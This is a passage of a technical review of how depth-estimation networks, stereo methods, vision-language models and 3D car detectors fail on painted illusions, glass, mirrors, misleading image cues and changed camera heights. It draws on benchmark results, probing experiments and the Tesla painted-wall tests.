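Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of real illusions, mostly chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements. About 80% are outdoor scenes and 40% lie on walkways. Annotators outlined each illusion and cut out any real people or objects standing on it. The researchers made four crops of each photograph, centred on the illusion, and paired each crop with the full view, which gave 1,872 pairs.

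Nobody measured the true depths, so the benchmark evaluates only shape. The surfaces are flat or gently curved, so a correct depth map should have few bumps or creases inside the outline. A program rescales the estimated depths inside the outline to a common range and calculates how sharply the slope changes from pixel to pixel. The benchmark derives two scores from these changes, and lower is better for both. The Deviation Composite Score (DCS) adds up the strongest 10% of the changes and combines the results for both views. The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) measures how much the average change differs between the full view and the crop.

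As a check, the researchers used an image editor to remove the illusions from four scenes. The DCS fell from 861 to 54.

| Model | DCS | CCS (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything Large | 495 | 0.60 |
| ZoeDepth | 589 | 1.51 |
| Depth Pro | 649 | 1.60 |
| MiDaS | 670 | 0.92 |
| Depth Anything V2 Large | 995 | 1.47 |
| Marigold | 1,427 | 4.70 |
| DepthFM | 2,083 | 10.13 |

Every model responded to the illusions, but the ranking is less informative than it looks. Depth Anything V2 scores about twice as badly as its predecessor, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to its sharper output, which gives imaginary objects crisper edges. Because of the rescaling, a false bump of 2 cm can also score the same as one of 2 m. On a flat surface, inverse depth (1/Z) changes at a constant rate across the image, but depth (Z) does not. A model that outputs depth can therefore be penalised for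 correctly estimating a receding pavement, unless someone converts its output to inverse depth first.

All the Depth Anything models produced stronger false structure in the crops than in the full views. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 estimated a patterned stretch of road as flat when the whole street was visible, but produced large obstacles when given only the patterned part. When the outdoor version of the model got an illusion right, it often relied on horizons and curbs. This suggests that the surroundings help a network identify the surface a picture lies on.

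But the comparison has two flaws. To line up the two views, the program enlarges part of the full-view depth map, which softens its edges and lowers its score. The edited control scenes don't rule out this effect, because a plain pavement has few edges to soften. The network also receives the illusion at higher magnification in the crop than in the full view. Noor and Arifin's method, which blanks out the surroundings and keeps the crop at its original size, would remove both problems.

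Losing the surroundings is an ordinary event for a robot. A camera close to a mural or behind a parked van sees little else.

### Teaching a network that the picture is flat

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in Depth Anything V2 Large. They froze the original network as a teacher and trained a copy through small add-on matrices with 4 million parameters, about 1% of the network. Inside each outlined illusion, the training penalised bumps and pulled the copy's depth towards simple surfaces. These surfaces were fitted to the teacher's depth in a thin band just outside the outline. Elsewhere, the copy had to reproduce the teacher's output. One training image in five was an ordinary street scene. The finished network needs no outlines and runs as fast as the original.

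The table compares the result with simpler alternatives. In the DA-2K benchmark, a model must pick the nearer of two marked points, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training method | DCS | DA-2K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59 | 96.1% |
| Without the flattening part | 989 | 97.1% |
| Without the part that preserves other depths | 43 | 94.0% |
| Ordinary retraining of the decoder | 70 | 87.5% |
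| Ordinary retraining of the encoder | 28 | 58.5% |

The full method brings the DCS almost down to the level of scenes without an illusion, but loses about one percentage point on DA-2K. Its errors on the standard datasets NYUv2 and KITTI barely change. A large drop in the DCS was to be expected, because the training penalises nearly the same quantity that the DCS measures. The DCS also means little by itself. The network in the last row has the best score but had lost most of its ability to tell near from far, and a network that returned a flat plane for every photograph would score even better.

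The method improves the network's guesses about suspicious patterns but gives it no new evidence about the scene. If a real pit and a pit drawn in chalk look the same in the photograph, the retrained network will treat them the same way, and it may now predict that both are flat. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on potholes, curbs or speed bumps. It still failed on a drawing of a prominently protruding cube and on a photorealistic scene at long distance.

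### Pictures mislead one camera, mirrors mislead two

*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares single-image networks with stereo networks, which match points between two cameras. Its dataset has almost 3,000 scenes and about 200,000 images of five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls or floors, printed pictures, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors.

Nearly all of the dataset is training data made from web videos. To label it, the researchers ran Depth Anything V2 and replaced its depths inside each illusion with a plane fitted to the surrounding surface. A program then synthesised the view from a second camera. For testing, they recorded 617 real frames in 72 scenes with a stereo camera and a LiDAR depth camera. The only illusions in these frames are paintings, pictures and screens.

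| Method | Input | Displacement wrong by more than 2 pixels | AbsRel | δ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | One image | 65.7% | 0.45 | 63.7% |
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 61.5% | 0.14 | 92.9% |
| Depth Pro, rescaled to the true depth | One image | 45.0% | 0.09 | 93.8% |
| VGGT | Two images | 53.3% | 0.13 | 78.5% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Two images | 24.3% | 0.04 | 99.2% |
| Yao and colleagues' combined method | Two images | 26.7% | 0.03 | 99.6% |

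RAFT-Stereo does well because it needs a detailed pattern that looks the same from both cameras, and a printed surface has one. VGGT, a large network that reconstructs scenes from several images, does much worse with the same two views. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues. A second camera therefore helps only if the network relies on the displacement between the views.

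Depth Anything V2 has a δ1 of 92.9% even though most of its displacements are wrong. If a model predicted that a hole painted on a surface 1 m away was 20 cm deep, the prediction would still count as correct under δ1.

The same test independently supports the retraining method of Nguyen and colleagues. Their version of Depth Anything V2, which was not trained on this dataset, reached an AbsRel of 0.03, about as good as stereo, after fitting a scale and an offset.

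*Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) introduces *MonoTrap*, a smaller but harder dataset. Its 26 scenes contain flat patterns that imitate holes in walls and floors, or transparent panels with something behind them. Depth Anything V2 had an AbsRel of 53%, against 5% for RAFT-Stereo. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the fit between relative and true depth includes the illusion, so a false hole distorts the scale of the whole image. A fitting method that ignores outliers reduced the error to 28%, still more than five times that of RAFT-Stereo.

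Stereo is at a disadvantage with mirrors. Both cameras see the reflected room as if through a window, so even correctly matched points give the reflection's depth rather than the mirror's. If a mirror is 2 m away and reflects a chair standing 3 m in front of the mirror, stereo places the chair 5 m away, 3 m behind the glass. Clear panes cause the same kind of error because the cameras match points on whatever is behind the glass.

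Single-image networks have only a limited advantage on transparent surfaces. On the transparent parts of Booster, a dataset with many shiny and transparent objects, Yao and colleagues found an average displacement error of 7.2 pixels for Depth Anything V2, a single-image network, and 9.6 for RAFT-Stereo, which uses two images. But Depth Anything V2 was off by more than 2 pixels at 78% of pixels, compared with 68% for RAFT-Stereo. Its average was lower because it made fewer very large errors.

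### How combined methods choose

Methods that combine stereo and single-image depth need a way to select the more reliable estimate in each region. Yao and colleagues give a vision-language model the photograph, both depth maps and a text prompt about materials on which stereo fails, such as glass and polished metal. Further layers turn the model's internal activity into a map of how reliable stereo is likely to be at each pixel. The program rescales the single-image depth to fit the stereo depth in the regions mapped as reliable, and a final network merges the two.

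Bartolomei and colleagues use geometry instead. Their network compares the two camera images in the usual way, and separately compares the surface directions that Depth Anything V2 estimates from each image. For mirrors, the program uses an explicit rule to suppress stereo matches behind the surface estimated from single images, wherever that surface is nearer than the stereo depth and consistent between the two views. During training, the researchers randomly corrupted one source or the other, so the network had to learn to rely on whichever was intact.

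On Booster, this reduced the share of pixels with an error above 2 pixels from 17.8% for RAFT-Stereo to 9.0%. On *MonoTrap*, the absolute relative error (AbsRel) fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, so accuracy did not suffer from adding a network that is fooled by every trap.

When a picture of open space fools a single-image network, stereo gives the nearer estimate, and when a mirror fools stereo, the single-image network often gives the nearer one. A robot that always acted on the nearer estimate would avoid a collision in both of these cases. However, it would also stop unnecessarily for chalk drawings of boulders, and it would gain no protection where both estimates are too far.

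### Two correct depths for one pixel

A pixel that shows clear glass has two correct depths, the distance to the pane and the distance to whatever is visible through it, but a depth map can store only one. Training labels are inconsistent about which one they record, because LiDAR may pass through glass that an ultrasonic sensor would detect, and rendering programs follow their own conventions.

*One Scene, Two Depths* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured whether each model returns the depth of the glass or of the background behind it. Its benchmark, MD-3k, has 3,161 photographs of glass with two marked points in each. Annotators recorded which point is nearer on the pane and which is nearer in the background. The two answers conflict in 1,378 photographs, for example when the left point is nearer on a slanted pane but the right point is nearer in the room behind it. In these photographs,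 the point a model ranks as nearer indicates which surface it follows.

| Model | Follows the glass | Follows the background |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything Large | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| DPT | 10.2% | 89.8% |
| UniDepthV2 Large | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Depth Anything V2 Large, outdoor version | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Marigold | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| Depth Anything V2 Large | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Depth Pro | 67.6% | 32.4% |
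| Depth Anything V2 Large, indoor version | 69.6% | 30.4% |

When the pane and the background put the two points in the same depth order, all these models rank the points correctly in about 95% of photographs or more, so general inaccuracy cannot explain the differences. The indoor and outdoor versions of Depth Anything V2 differ mainly in their final training data, so that data is the most likely reason for the gap between them. But the test checks only the order of two points, so a model could place the surface between the pane and the background, where nothing exists, and still count as following one of them.

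For a moving robot, the distance to the glass matters more than the distance to the background, because a glass door will stop it whatever lies behind. Even the models that favour the glass give the depth of the background in about a third of these photographs. A benchmark whose LiDAR labels come from behind the glass would score those predictions as correct. Depth cameras have a related problem with the transparent objects that robot arms handle.

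Xu and colleagues found that some models can produce both answers. They passed each photograph through a filter that keeps fine edges and removes broad areas of light and dark, then ran the unchanged network on the result. Depth Anything V2 Large followed the glass in 65.3% of the conflicting cases with the original photographs, but in only 15.9% with the filtered ones. Its two depth maps together gave both orders correctly in 52.2% of these cases, which no single map can do. The filter hardly changed the results of the first Depth Anything, and the method fails on textured, semi-transparent surfaces. It also needs labelled examples to show which map belongs to which surface, so it is more useful for studying models than for guiding a robot.

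### The painted-wall demonstration

In March 2025 the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober tested a Tesla Model Y, which relies on cameras alone, against a wall made to look like the road ahead. According to Hagerty, the wall was foam board covered with fabric printed with a photograph. Popular Science reported in *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* that the Tesla went through the wall at 40 mph, while a Lexus prototype with LiDAR slowed to a stop.

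Dnistran notes in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (2025) that Rober was using Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance, rather than the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD). The fan site Tesla Oracle says in *Tesla FSD v13 passes the 'painted wall test' while FSD v12 fails* (2025) that Rober did not disclose the software version or the car's model year, which would have identified its computer. An update to George's *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* (2025) lists further doubts: Autopilot seemed to be off in parts of the video, Rober had used several takes, and the LiDAR company Luminar, which supplied the Lexus, promoted the result.

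Rober then published raw footage in which Autopilot switches off 17 frames before the impact. In *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*, Tangermann quotes Rober as saying that neither pedal was pressed. The switch-off matters less than the argument about it suggested, because by then the car could no longer stop in time. At 30 frames a second, 17 frames last 0.57 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph covers about 10 m, and hard braking from that speed takes roughly 23 m. Tesla Oracle raises a more serious objection, that a driver could have accelerated by hand and engaged Autopilot only at the last moment.

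Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test later that month with FSD switched on:

| Car | Computer | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Y | Hardware 3 | FSD 12.5.4.2 | Did not detect the wall; Paul had to brake on every run |
| Cybertruck | Hardware 4 | FSD 13.2.8 | Showed the wall on its screen early and stopped on every run |

The newer system can stop for such a wall, but it is unclear why, because the two vehicles had different cameras, computers and software. The light also differed, since Paul drove the Cybertruck in the evening, as MotorBiscuit points out.

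Neither test shows which cue was at fault. The photograph on the wall supplied position, size, perspective and texture, so any of them could have caused the failure. Depth estimation may not have failed at all, since a driving system could estimate the wall's distance correctly but not classify it as an obstacle, or detect it and decide not to brake. The cars were also moving, so their cameras recorded the changes between frames that distinguish a wall from a road. The older systems either did not use this evidence or gave it too little weight.

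Driving the same car, with the same software version, at a wall printed with a road scene and at a blank wall would show whether the picture mattered. Raising the printed horizon or printing a road of the wrong width would then help show which cues the car relies on.

Tesla has since released FSD 14.3 for cars with the newer computer, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. The failures in Paul's Model Y may remain relevant, because Futurism estimated in 2025 that potentially hundreds of thousands of cars still had the older computer.

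## Depth that vision-language models represent but do not use

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It produces no depth map to inspect, so depth errors appear only in its answers, for instance when someone asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Developers now build many robot policies and planners on such models. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites π0.5 and OpenVLA, which turn images and instructions into robot actions. None of the studies below tested a robot, but a planner that misjudges which of a mug and a bottle is closer could send the robot's arm into the bottle.

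When a vision-language model gets depth order wrong, it may have failed to extract the right order from the image, or it may represent the right order internally but base its answer on another cue. Evidence from 2026 points to the second explanation more often than one might expect, though the evidence is less clear than it looks from the headline numbers alone.

### Size and position against true depth

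Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven models which of two objects was closer. They rendered pairs of simple shapes in a room, between 2.5 and 7 m from the camera and at least 1 m apart in depth, with 500 scenes in each of four groups:

- Consistent: the nearer object looks larger and sits lower in the image.
- Size conflict: the nearer object looks smaller, and both are equally high in the image.
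- Vertical conflict: the nearer object is higher in the image, and both look equally large.
- Decorrelated: the nearer object is larger as often as smaller, and higher as often as lower.

Qwen3-VL-8B was correct in 94.4% of the consistent scenes, 50.2% of the size conflicts and 42.8% of the vertical conflicts. Guessing would score 50% in each. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored 98.6%, 42.0% and 7.4%, so it picked the lower, farther object in about 93% of the vertical conflicts. Vertical position misled the models more than size did in eight of the eleven cases.

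These rendered conflicts are a harsh test. When two objects look equally large and stand on the same flat floor, the nearer one cannot appear higher in the image, so the renderings have to float it in the air to place it there. The remaining cues to its distance include shading and fog that thickens with depth, and neither matters much in an ordinary room.

The pattern was the same but milder in photographs. Zou and Marttinen selected object pairs from SUN RGB-D, a set of indoor photographs with depth-camera measurements. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 89.2% on consistent pairs to 75.0% under vertical conflict, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's fell from 86.2% to 46.5%. In the full pool of photographs, the lower object was nearer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, while the larger object was nearer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. Vertical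 position therefore predicted depth better than size did. Learning from such photographs could explain why the models rely more on position, but these figures do not prove the cause.

### Reading the order with a linear probe

A vision-language model turns each patch of the image into a token, a long list of numbers that every layer of the network updates. Zou and Marttinen averaged the tokens covering object A, did the same for object B, and subtracted one average from the other to get a single list d. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in d by a weight and adds up the results:

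**probability that A is nearer = σ(w · d + b)**

The vector w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A fitting program chooses w and b to match the true order on training scenes, while the vision-language model stays unchanged. Zou and Marttinen used the decorrelated scenes for fitting because neither size nor vertical position alone predicts the order in them.

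In the rendered vertical conflicts, the depth order read from Qwen3-VL-8B's object tokens was correct in 99.0% of scenes, while the model's answers were correct in 42.8%. So in at least 56% of the scenes, the tokens contained the correct order but the model answered incorrectly.

Two controls support this reading. When grey images replaced the photographs but object positions stayed the same, accuracy on real vertical conflicts fell from 82.6% to 40.3%, so the signal depends on image content. The probe was also equally accurate on combinations of object categories that were missing from its training data, which means it had not simply learned that cups tend to be nearer than sofas.

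The probe's 99.0% calls for some caution because the fog changes each object's colour with its distance. A probe that detected haze would do very well in these scenes without any broader information about the layout. In photographs, the gap between the probe and the model's answers was much smaller for Qwen3-VL-8B (82.6% against 75.0%) but remained large for Gemma-4-12B (about 83% against 39.6%).

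### What a successful probe proves

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information, or even that the information came from the image.

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show that recovering a correct answer from a model's internal activity does not prove that the model has unused knowledge of the scene. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object lay relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. For above and below, a probe recovered the correct answer 94% of the time, while the model answered correctly 59% of the time. Amplifying the relevant direction in the model's internal activity raised its accuracy to 79%, but the same edit helped almost as much when the model received a blank grey image. The model tended to answer "above", and both the probe and the edit had picked up that tendency.

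The model failed differently on front-and-back questions. It scored 31% with the picture and 45% without it, so it did use the image, but in the wrong direction. It answered near-and-far questions correctly on two other benchmarks. The reversal therefore seems specific to front-and-back questions rather than depth in general, perhaps because the model learned a different convention for "in front of".

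The *DepthCues* probes have similar limits. Danier and colleagues used small non-linear networks, which can compute more on their own than linear probes can. Besides finding the horizon, the tasks were to match shadows to objects, detect occlusion, find vanishing points, tell which of two objects was larger in actual size, and order patches of a textured plane by depth. None of the 20 vision models did best on every cue, and those trained on single images were mostly weak on texture.

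SigLIP, which was trained only to match pictures with captions, scored higher overall on depth cues than the depth network MiDaS. Several vision-language models use SigLIP to process images, so a lack of depth cues in its output is unlikely to explain all their errors. Across the 20 models, those with higher cue scores also tended to estimate depth better. This correlation suggests that models use the cues to estimate depth, but does not prove it, because larger and better-trained models may improve at both.

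Danier and colleagues also trained DINOv2 directly on the cues. On the photo dataset DIW, the share of point pairs it put in the wrong depth order fell only from 11.99% to 11.72%, and this improvement required combining the new features with the original ones.

### Strengthening the signal

A stronger test of use is to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, had already found that such models attach location information to the words for objects, and tested whether it affects the answers. Zou and Marttinen edited the image tokens instead:

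1. A program computes v · d, where v is the direction found by the probe. A positive result means that A seems nearer.
2. It adds a multiple of v to the tokens of the object that seems nearer and subtracts the same amount from the tokens of the other.
3. The remaining layers run as usual and produce an answer.

The edit strengthens whichever depth order the probe finds, so it doesn't need the test image's true depth, but it pushes the model toward the wrong answer when the probe is wrong. The table gives accuracy before and after the edit.

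| Model | Rendered, vertical conflict | Rendered, size conflict | Photos, consistent | Photos, vertical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 → 71.4% | 50.2 → 90.8% | 89.2 → 87.9% | 75.0 → 80.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 → 47.0% | 42.0 → 83.6% | 86.2 → 85.2% | 46.5 → 61.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.2 → 48.6% | 44.2 → 73.2% | 84.6 → 84.6% | 54.9 → 53.5% |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 → 32.2% | 39.0 → 44.8% | 87.5 → 87.5% | 63.2 → 63.2% |
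| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0 → 37.6% | 43.2 → 51.8% | 85.2 → 78.4% | 39.6 → 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8 → 57.0% | 32.6 → 53.4% | 86.9 → 78.0% | 52.8 → 47.2% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, edits along random directions had almost no effect, and reversing the edit shifted the answers in the opposite direction. Simpler remedies failed. Telling the model to ignore size and height lowered its accuracy in both rendered conflicts, and supplying a predicted depth map raised accuracy under vertical conflict to only 51.8%.

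The edit did little for InternVL3-38B and made both Gemma models worse on photographs. In Gemma-4-12B, most of the new errors on consistent photographs occurred even though the probe predicted the right order. The rest of the network may respond differently to a direction from which a classifier can decode the order.

Even where the edit works, it shows the effect of an amplified depth signal, and the normal signal may have much less effect. Without the edit, Qwen3-VL-8B's preference for one object barely varied with the strength of the depth signal in rendered scenes, but it followed the signal in photographs. "Represented but not used" therefore fairly describes the rendered conflicts, while in photographs the model seems to use depth but give it too little weight.

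The edit is also not yet a repair that a robot could rely on. It requires an outline of both objects and separate tuning for each model and type of image. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the depth questions of CV-Bench, an established benchmark, from 95.7% to 93.5%.

### From depth order to clearance

Steering between two objects requires knowing more than which one is nearer. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested five relations in rendered scenes of four to eight simple shapes: whether one object is closer than another, is taller than another, touches another, stands between two others, or would fit through a gap. For each relation, Dan identified the cue that someone judging from the flat image alone would use, such as comparing widths in pixels, and balanced the true-or-false statements so that the cue gave the right answer exactly half the time.

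What Dan calls the shortcut gap is a model's accuracy on the statements where the cue doesn't mislead minus its accuracy on those where it does. A model that followed only the cue would have a gap of 100 points, and one that ignored it should have a gap near zero. The table shows three commercial models at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much they reason before answering. The last three columns refer to the medium tier.

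| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Fits | Between | Touching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +20 | +21 | +18 | +32 | +45 | +27 |
| GPT-5.5 | +37 | +35 | +29 | +65 | +43 | +50 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +24 | +25 | +24 | +45 | +43 | +18 |

The relation had a large effect, while difficulty had little. The gap for "closer" was between −2 and 0, which rules out reliance on pixel area for that relation. It does not test reliance on vertical position, because the lower object was nearer in every "closer" statement.

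The gaps for "between" and "touching" are hard to interpret because the misleading cases were also difficult in other ways. Many of the misleading "between" cases were borderline, and in every misleading case where two objects did touch, a third object hid the point of contact. The gaps for "fits" are the easiest to interpret. After adjustment for occlusion, closeness to the threshold and other sources of difficulty, they were still 24 points for Opus 5.5, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Gemini on the medium tier.

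It is also the relation that matters most for a moving robot. With the driving camera from the earlier examples, a gap 0.8 m wide and 2 m away spans 288 pixels. A trolley 1 m wide and 4 m away spans only 180 pixels, so it looks narrow enough to pass but is too wide to fit. On 30 medium items of this dangerous kind, Opus 5.5 answered 83% correctly, GPT-5.5 47% and Gemini 43%.

Higher reasoning effort helped but did not solve the problem. Opus 5.5's gap for "fits" fell from 32 to 10 points, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading items rose from 33% to 57%.

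Dan then supplied the missing information in different forms. With exact ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, all three models answered at least 99% of the statements correctly, so they can reason about clearance once they have the layout. Pixel measurements and each object's depth reduced the "fits" gaps to between 10 and 20 points. A depth map, added as a second image, reduced the overall gap by only 4 to 8 points. For a robot with a depth sensor, the model's accuracy may therefore depend on whether the software gives it coordinates or a depth map.

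When Dan asked the models to draw each scene from above, they mostly kept the order of the objects but compressed the distances between them. On medium scenes, Opus 5.5's maps retained 0.83 of the true ratio of depth to width, GPT-5.5's 0.61 and Gemini's 0.63. Copying positions from the picture would have given 0.61. People also underestimate depth relative to width, and Opus 5.5 corrected for the picture's compression of depth about as much as human observers do in real scenes.

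Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model, produced maps with only a quarter of the true depth-to-width ratio, yet a linear probe of the model explained 93% of the variation in the objects' depth. However, a linear regression on exact pixel measurements, with no vision-language model involved, explained 87%, and a more flexible method explained 95%. The probe therefore shows that the information in the picture reaches the language model, but not that the model has already worked out the layout.

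### Fine-tuned models and line of sight

*The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference between depth order and layout. The study tested 327 models and 33 people on realistic scenes containing a green camera and a red ball. In one task they decided which object was nearer, and in another, whether the ball was visible from the green camera.

People were right 75% of the time on depth order and 87% on visibility. The models were tested with linear probes, or with prompts for the vision-language models. Many came close to human accuracy on depth order and three exceeded it, but the best reached only 54% on visibility. Further training on the visibility task brought four models up to the human level.

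Linsley and colleagues then moved the camera and ball past an obstacle in small steps, so that the obstacle blocked the line of sight in some positions and not in others. The best retrained model scored 66%, while people scored 87%. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to use the objects' size and location instead of tracing the line of sight.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Maps of the influential pixels showed that the models attended to the right objects, but didn't show which properties of those objects mattered. Only three people took the final test, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment is still a useful warning about fine-tuning, because training on the exact task raised the score without teaching the models a method that worked when the scene changed.

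### Larger models and more spatial training

Increasing model size has not consistently reduced the effect. In Zou and Marttinen's rendered scenes, larger versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 4 did better under vertical conflict, some only slightly, but worse under size conflict. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on size conflicts fell from 54.8% with 4 billion parameters to 34.6% with 32 billion. On photographs, the larger InternVL3 and Gemma models did better in both kinds of conflict, so the decline may be specific to the rendered scenes.

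Min and colleagues studied spatial fine-tuning, which is further training on questions about where things are. They split the depth questions from two benchmarks by whether the farther object appeared higher in the image, as it usually does, or lower. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the farther object appeared lower.

| Model | Loss on CV-Bench | Loss on EmbSpatial-Bench |
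|---|---|---|
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 34.4 | 21.9 |
| With 80,000 spatial examples | 20.8 | 42.2 |
| With 2 million | 3.4 | 19.6 |
| RoboRefer-2B, same base, over 20 million | 3.5 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.1 | 22.1 |
| With 2 million spatial examples | 8.2 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.3 | 31.6 |

The gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary and misleading questions can shrink without the model getting better. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's gap on CV-Bench shrank after fine-tuning mainly because its accuracy on the ordinary questions fell from 75.5% to 62.0%. RoboRefer still has a 27-point gap on EmbSpatial-Bench, but it answers 59.7% of the misleading questions there correctly, compared with 27.1% for its base model. Large amounts of spatial training clearly help, even where the bias remains.

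Synthetic scenes can hide a model's remaining reliance on height in the image as a cue to distance. Min and colleagues also rendered a tunnel with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling, so that height no longer indicates distance. RoboRefer and Qwen3-VL-235B lost only about 5 and 7 points there, but much more on the photographs in EmbSpatial-Bench. The EmbSpatial-Bench losses were measured on 129 misleading questions, which may be harder for other reasons too, but a good result in the tunnel evidently does not guarantee one in photographs.

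The commercial models Dan tested now make few mistakes about depth order, scoring between 95.0% and 98.2% on 600 CV-Bench photographs. Most of their remaining errors came from the 88 photographs in which the lower object was farther away, where their accuracy fell by 10 to 22 points. For Opus 5.5, that drop reflects only a handful of photographs, since it made 11 errors in all. In a small rendered test with objects on pedestals, the three models correctly answered 15 or 16 of the 16 questions in which height was misleading. Dan suggests the errors in photographs may arise where it is hard to see what surface the two objects share.

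## Driving with changed camera mounts and unfamiliar obstacles

Driving depends more on the distances to particular vehicles and people than on a distance for every pixel. Many driving systems therefore use a 3D detector, a network that estimates the position, size and heading of a box around each object it recognises. A detector that works from one image faces the same ambiguity as a depth network. Most were also trained on images from cameras at roughly the height of a passenger car, but the same software may later run on a knee-high delivery robot or a truck.

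### Moving the camera by 70 centimetres

*CHARM3R* measured the effect in the driving simulator CARLA, because public datasets don't show the same streets from several camera heights. It trained a detector called GUP Net on 25,000 images from one simulated town, all taken from car height, and tested it on 5,000 images from another town, with the camera between 0.70 m below and 0.76 m above that height.

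The score is average precision, which rewards a detector for finding real cars and penalises it for false boxes. The strict version counts a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the volume the two cover together. To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replaced some of the detector's estimates with true values.

| GUP Net variant | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
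|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 9.46% | 53.82% | 7.23% |
| With true object sizes | 10.32% | 56.24% | 7.20% |
| With true depth | 34.82% | 69.99% | 39.03% |
| With true depth, sideways and vertical position | 65.44% | 82.36% | 80.70% |
| Trained at the tested height | 70.96% | 53.82% | 62.25% |

Depth is the largest source of error, and its share may be larger than the table shows. A detector normally calculates an object's sideways and vertical position from its depth, so correcting the depth alone leaves those positions wrong.

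The errors look much less dramatic in metres, with an average depth error of −0.63 m for the raised camera and +0.53 m for the lowered one. For a car 4.5 m long, an otherwise perfect box shifted 0.8 m along the road fails the strict criterion. When the required overlap was 50%, which tolerates a 1.5 m shift, accuracy fell from 76% to about 41% at both heights. So the drop from 54% to 7% mostly reflects boxes in slightly the wrong place. However, the average depth error hides larger errors that cancel each other, and it covers only objects that the detector located well in the image.

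Lowering the camera makes objects seem farther away than they are. A small robot running software trained on cars would therefore tend to overestimate its distance to obstacles, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

### Why the estimated depth drifts

GUP Net's depth is a regressed depth, meaning that training fitted the network's output directly to true distances. *CHARM3R* explains the drift with a simplified model in which the estimate falls by β metres for every pixel row that an object's centre moves down the image. Raising the camera by ΔH moves the centre of an object at distance Z down by fΔH/Z pixels, so the estimate changes by

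**−β f ΔH / Z**

This correctly predicts the direction of the effect for both height changes but greatly overestimates its size. Suppose the 200 rows below the horizon in the driving camera from the earlier examples cover 60 m of distance, or 0.3 m per row. Raising the camera by 0.76 m moves a car at 20 m down by 27 pixels, so the model predicts that the distance estimate will be about 8 m too short, while the measured average was 0.63 m.

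GUP Net therefore can't be relying mainly on vertical position. Its design suggests that it relies mainly on apparent size, since it applies the size formula to an object's estimated true height and then adds a learned correction. Apparent size barely changes when the camera moves up or down, so a detector that relies mainly on size and partly on position should make only a small error.

Lian, Ye and colleagues (2021) found direct evidence that 3D detectors use size in *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection*. They pasted cars into KITTI scenes and changed only the size or only the vertical position. Both changes affected the estimated depth, but size had the stronger effect. In a similar experiment by van Dijk and de Croon, depth networks had ignored size. A plausible reason for the difference is that a detector's training labels include the true dimensions of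 every car, while depth maps do not.

### A theorem that needs a different explanation

The CHARM3R method adds a second depth estimate, calculated from the ground formula with the current camera height. According to a theorem in the CHARM3R paper, this estimate also drifts, but in the opposite direction. If the camera rises by ΔH, the estimate should be too large by about fΔH/(y − yₕ). The simulated cars imitate those of the nuScenes dataset, whose camera sits 1.51 m above the road. From that height, a rise of 0.76 m should make a car at 20 m appear 10 m too far away.

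The geometry doesn't support this. After a camera at height Y rises by ΔH, the contact point lies f(Y + ΔH)/Z pixels below the horizon, and the formula with the new height gives

**f(Y + ΔH) ÷ [f(Y + ΔH) / Z] = Z**

With an exact contact point and the correct new height, the error is zero at every distance. The published proof gets a positive error because it keeps ΔH in the numerator but drops ΔH/Z from the denominator, on the grounds that ΔH is small compared with Z. But Y is also small compared with Z, and the proof keeps Y/Z in the denominator. Since ΔH is 0.76 and Y is 1.51, the dropped term is half as large as the remaining one at every distance.

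Even so, the ground-based estimate drifts when used alone. Its average error was +0.55 m with the raised camera and −0.80 m with the lowered one. Something other than the formula must cause this, most likely an error in the contact point. The network infers this point from the detected box, using a correction it learned at a single camera height. If its guess is shifted slightly towards where contact points lay in training, the errors would have the observed signs. For a car at 20 m and a focal length of 721 pixels, a point 2.2 pixels too high would explain the overestimate and one 1.2 pixels too low the underestimate. The depth networks showed a similar bias towards their training setup in the pitch experiments.

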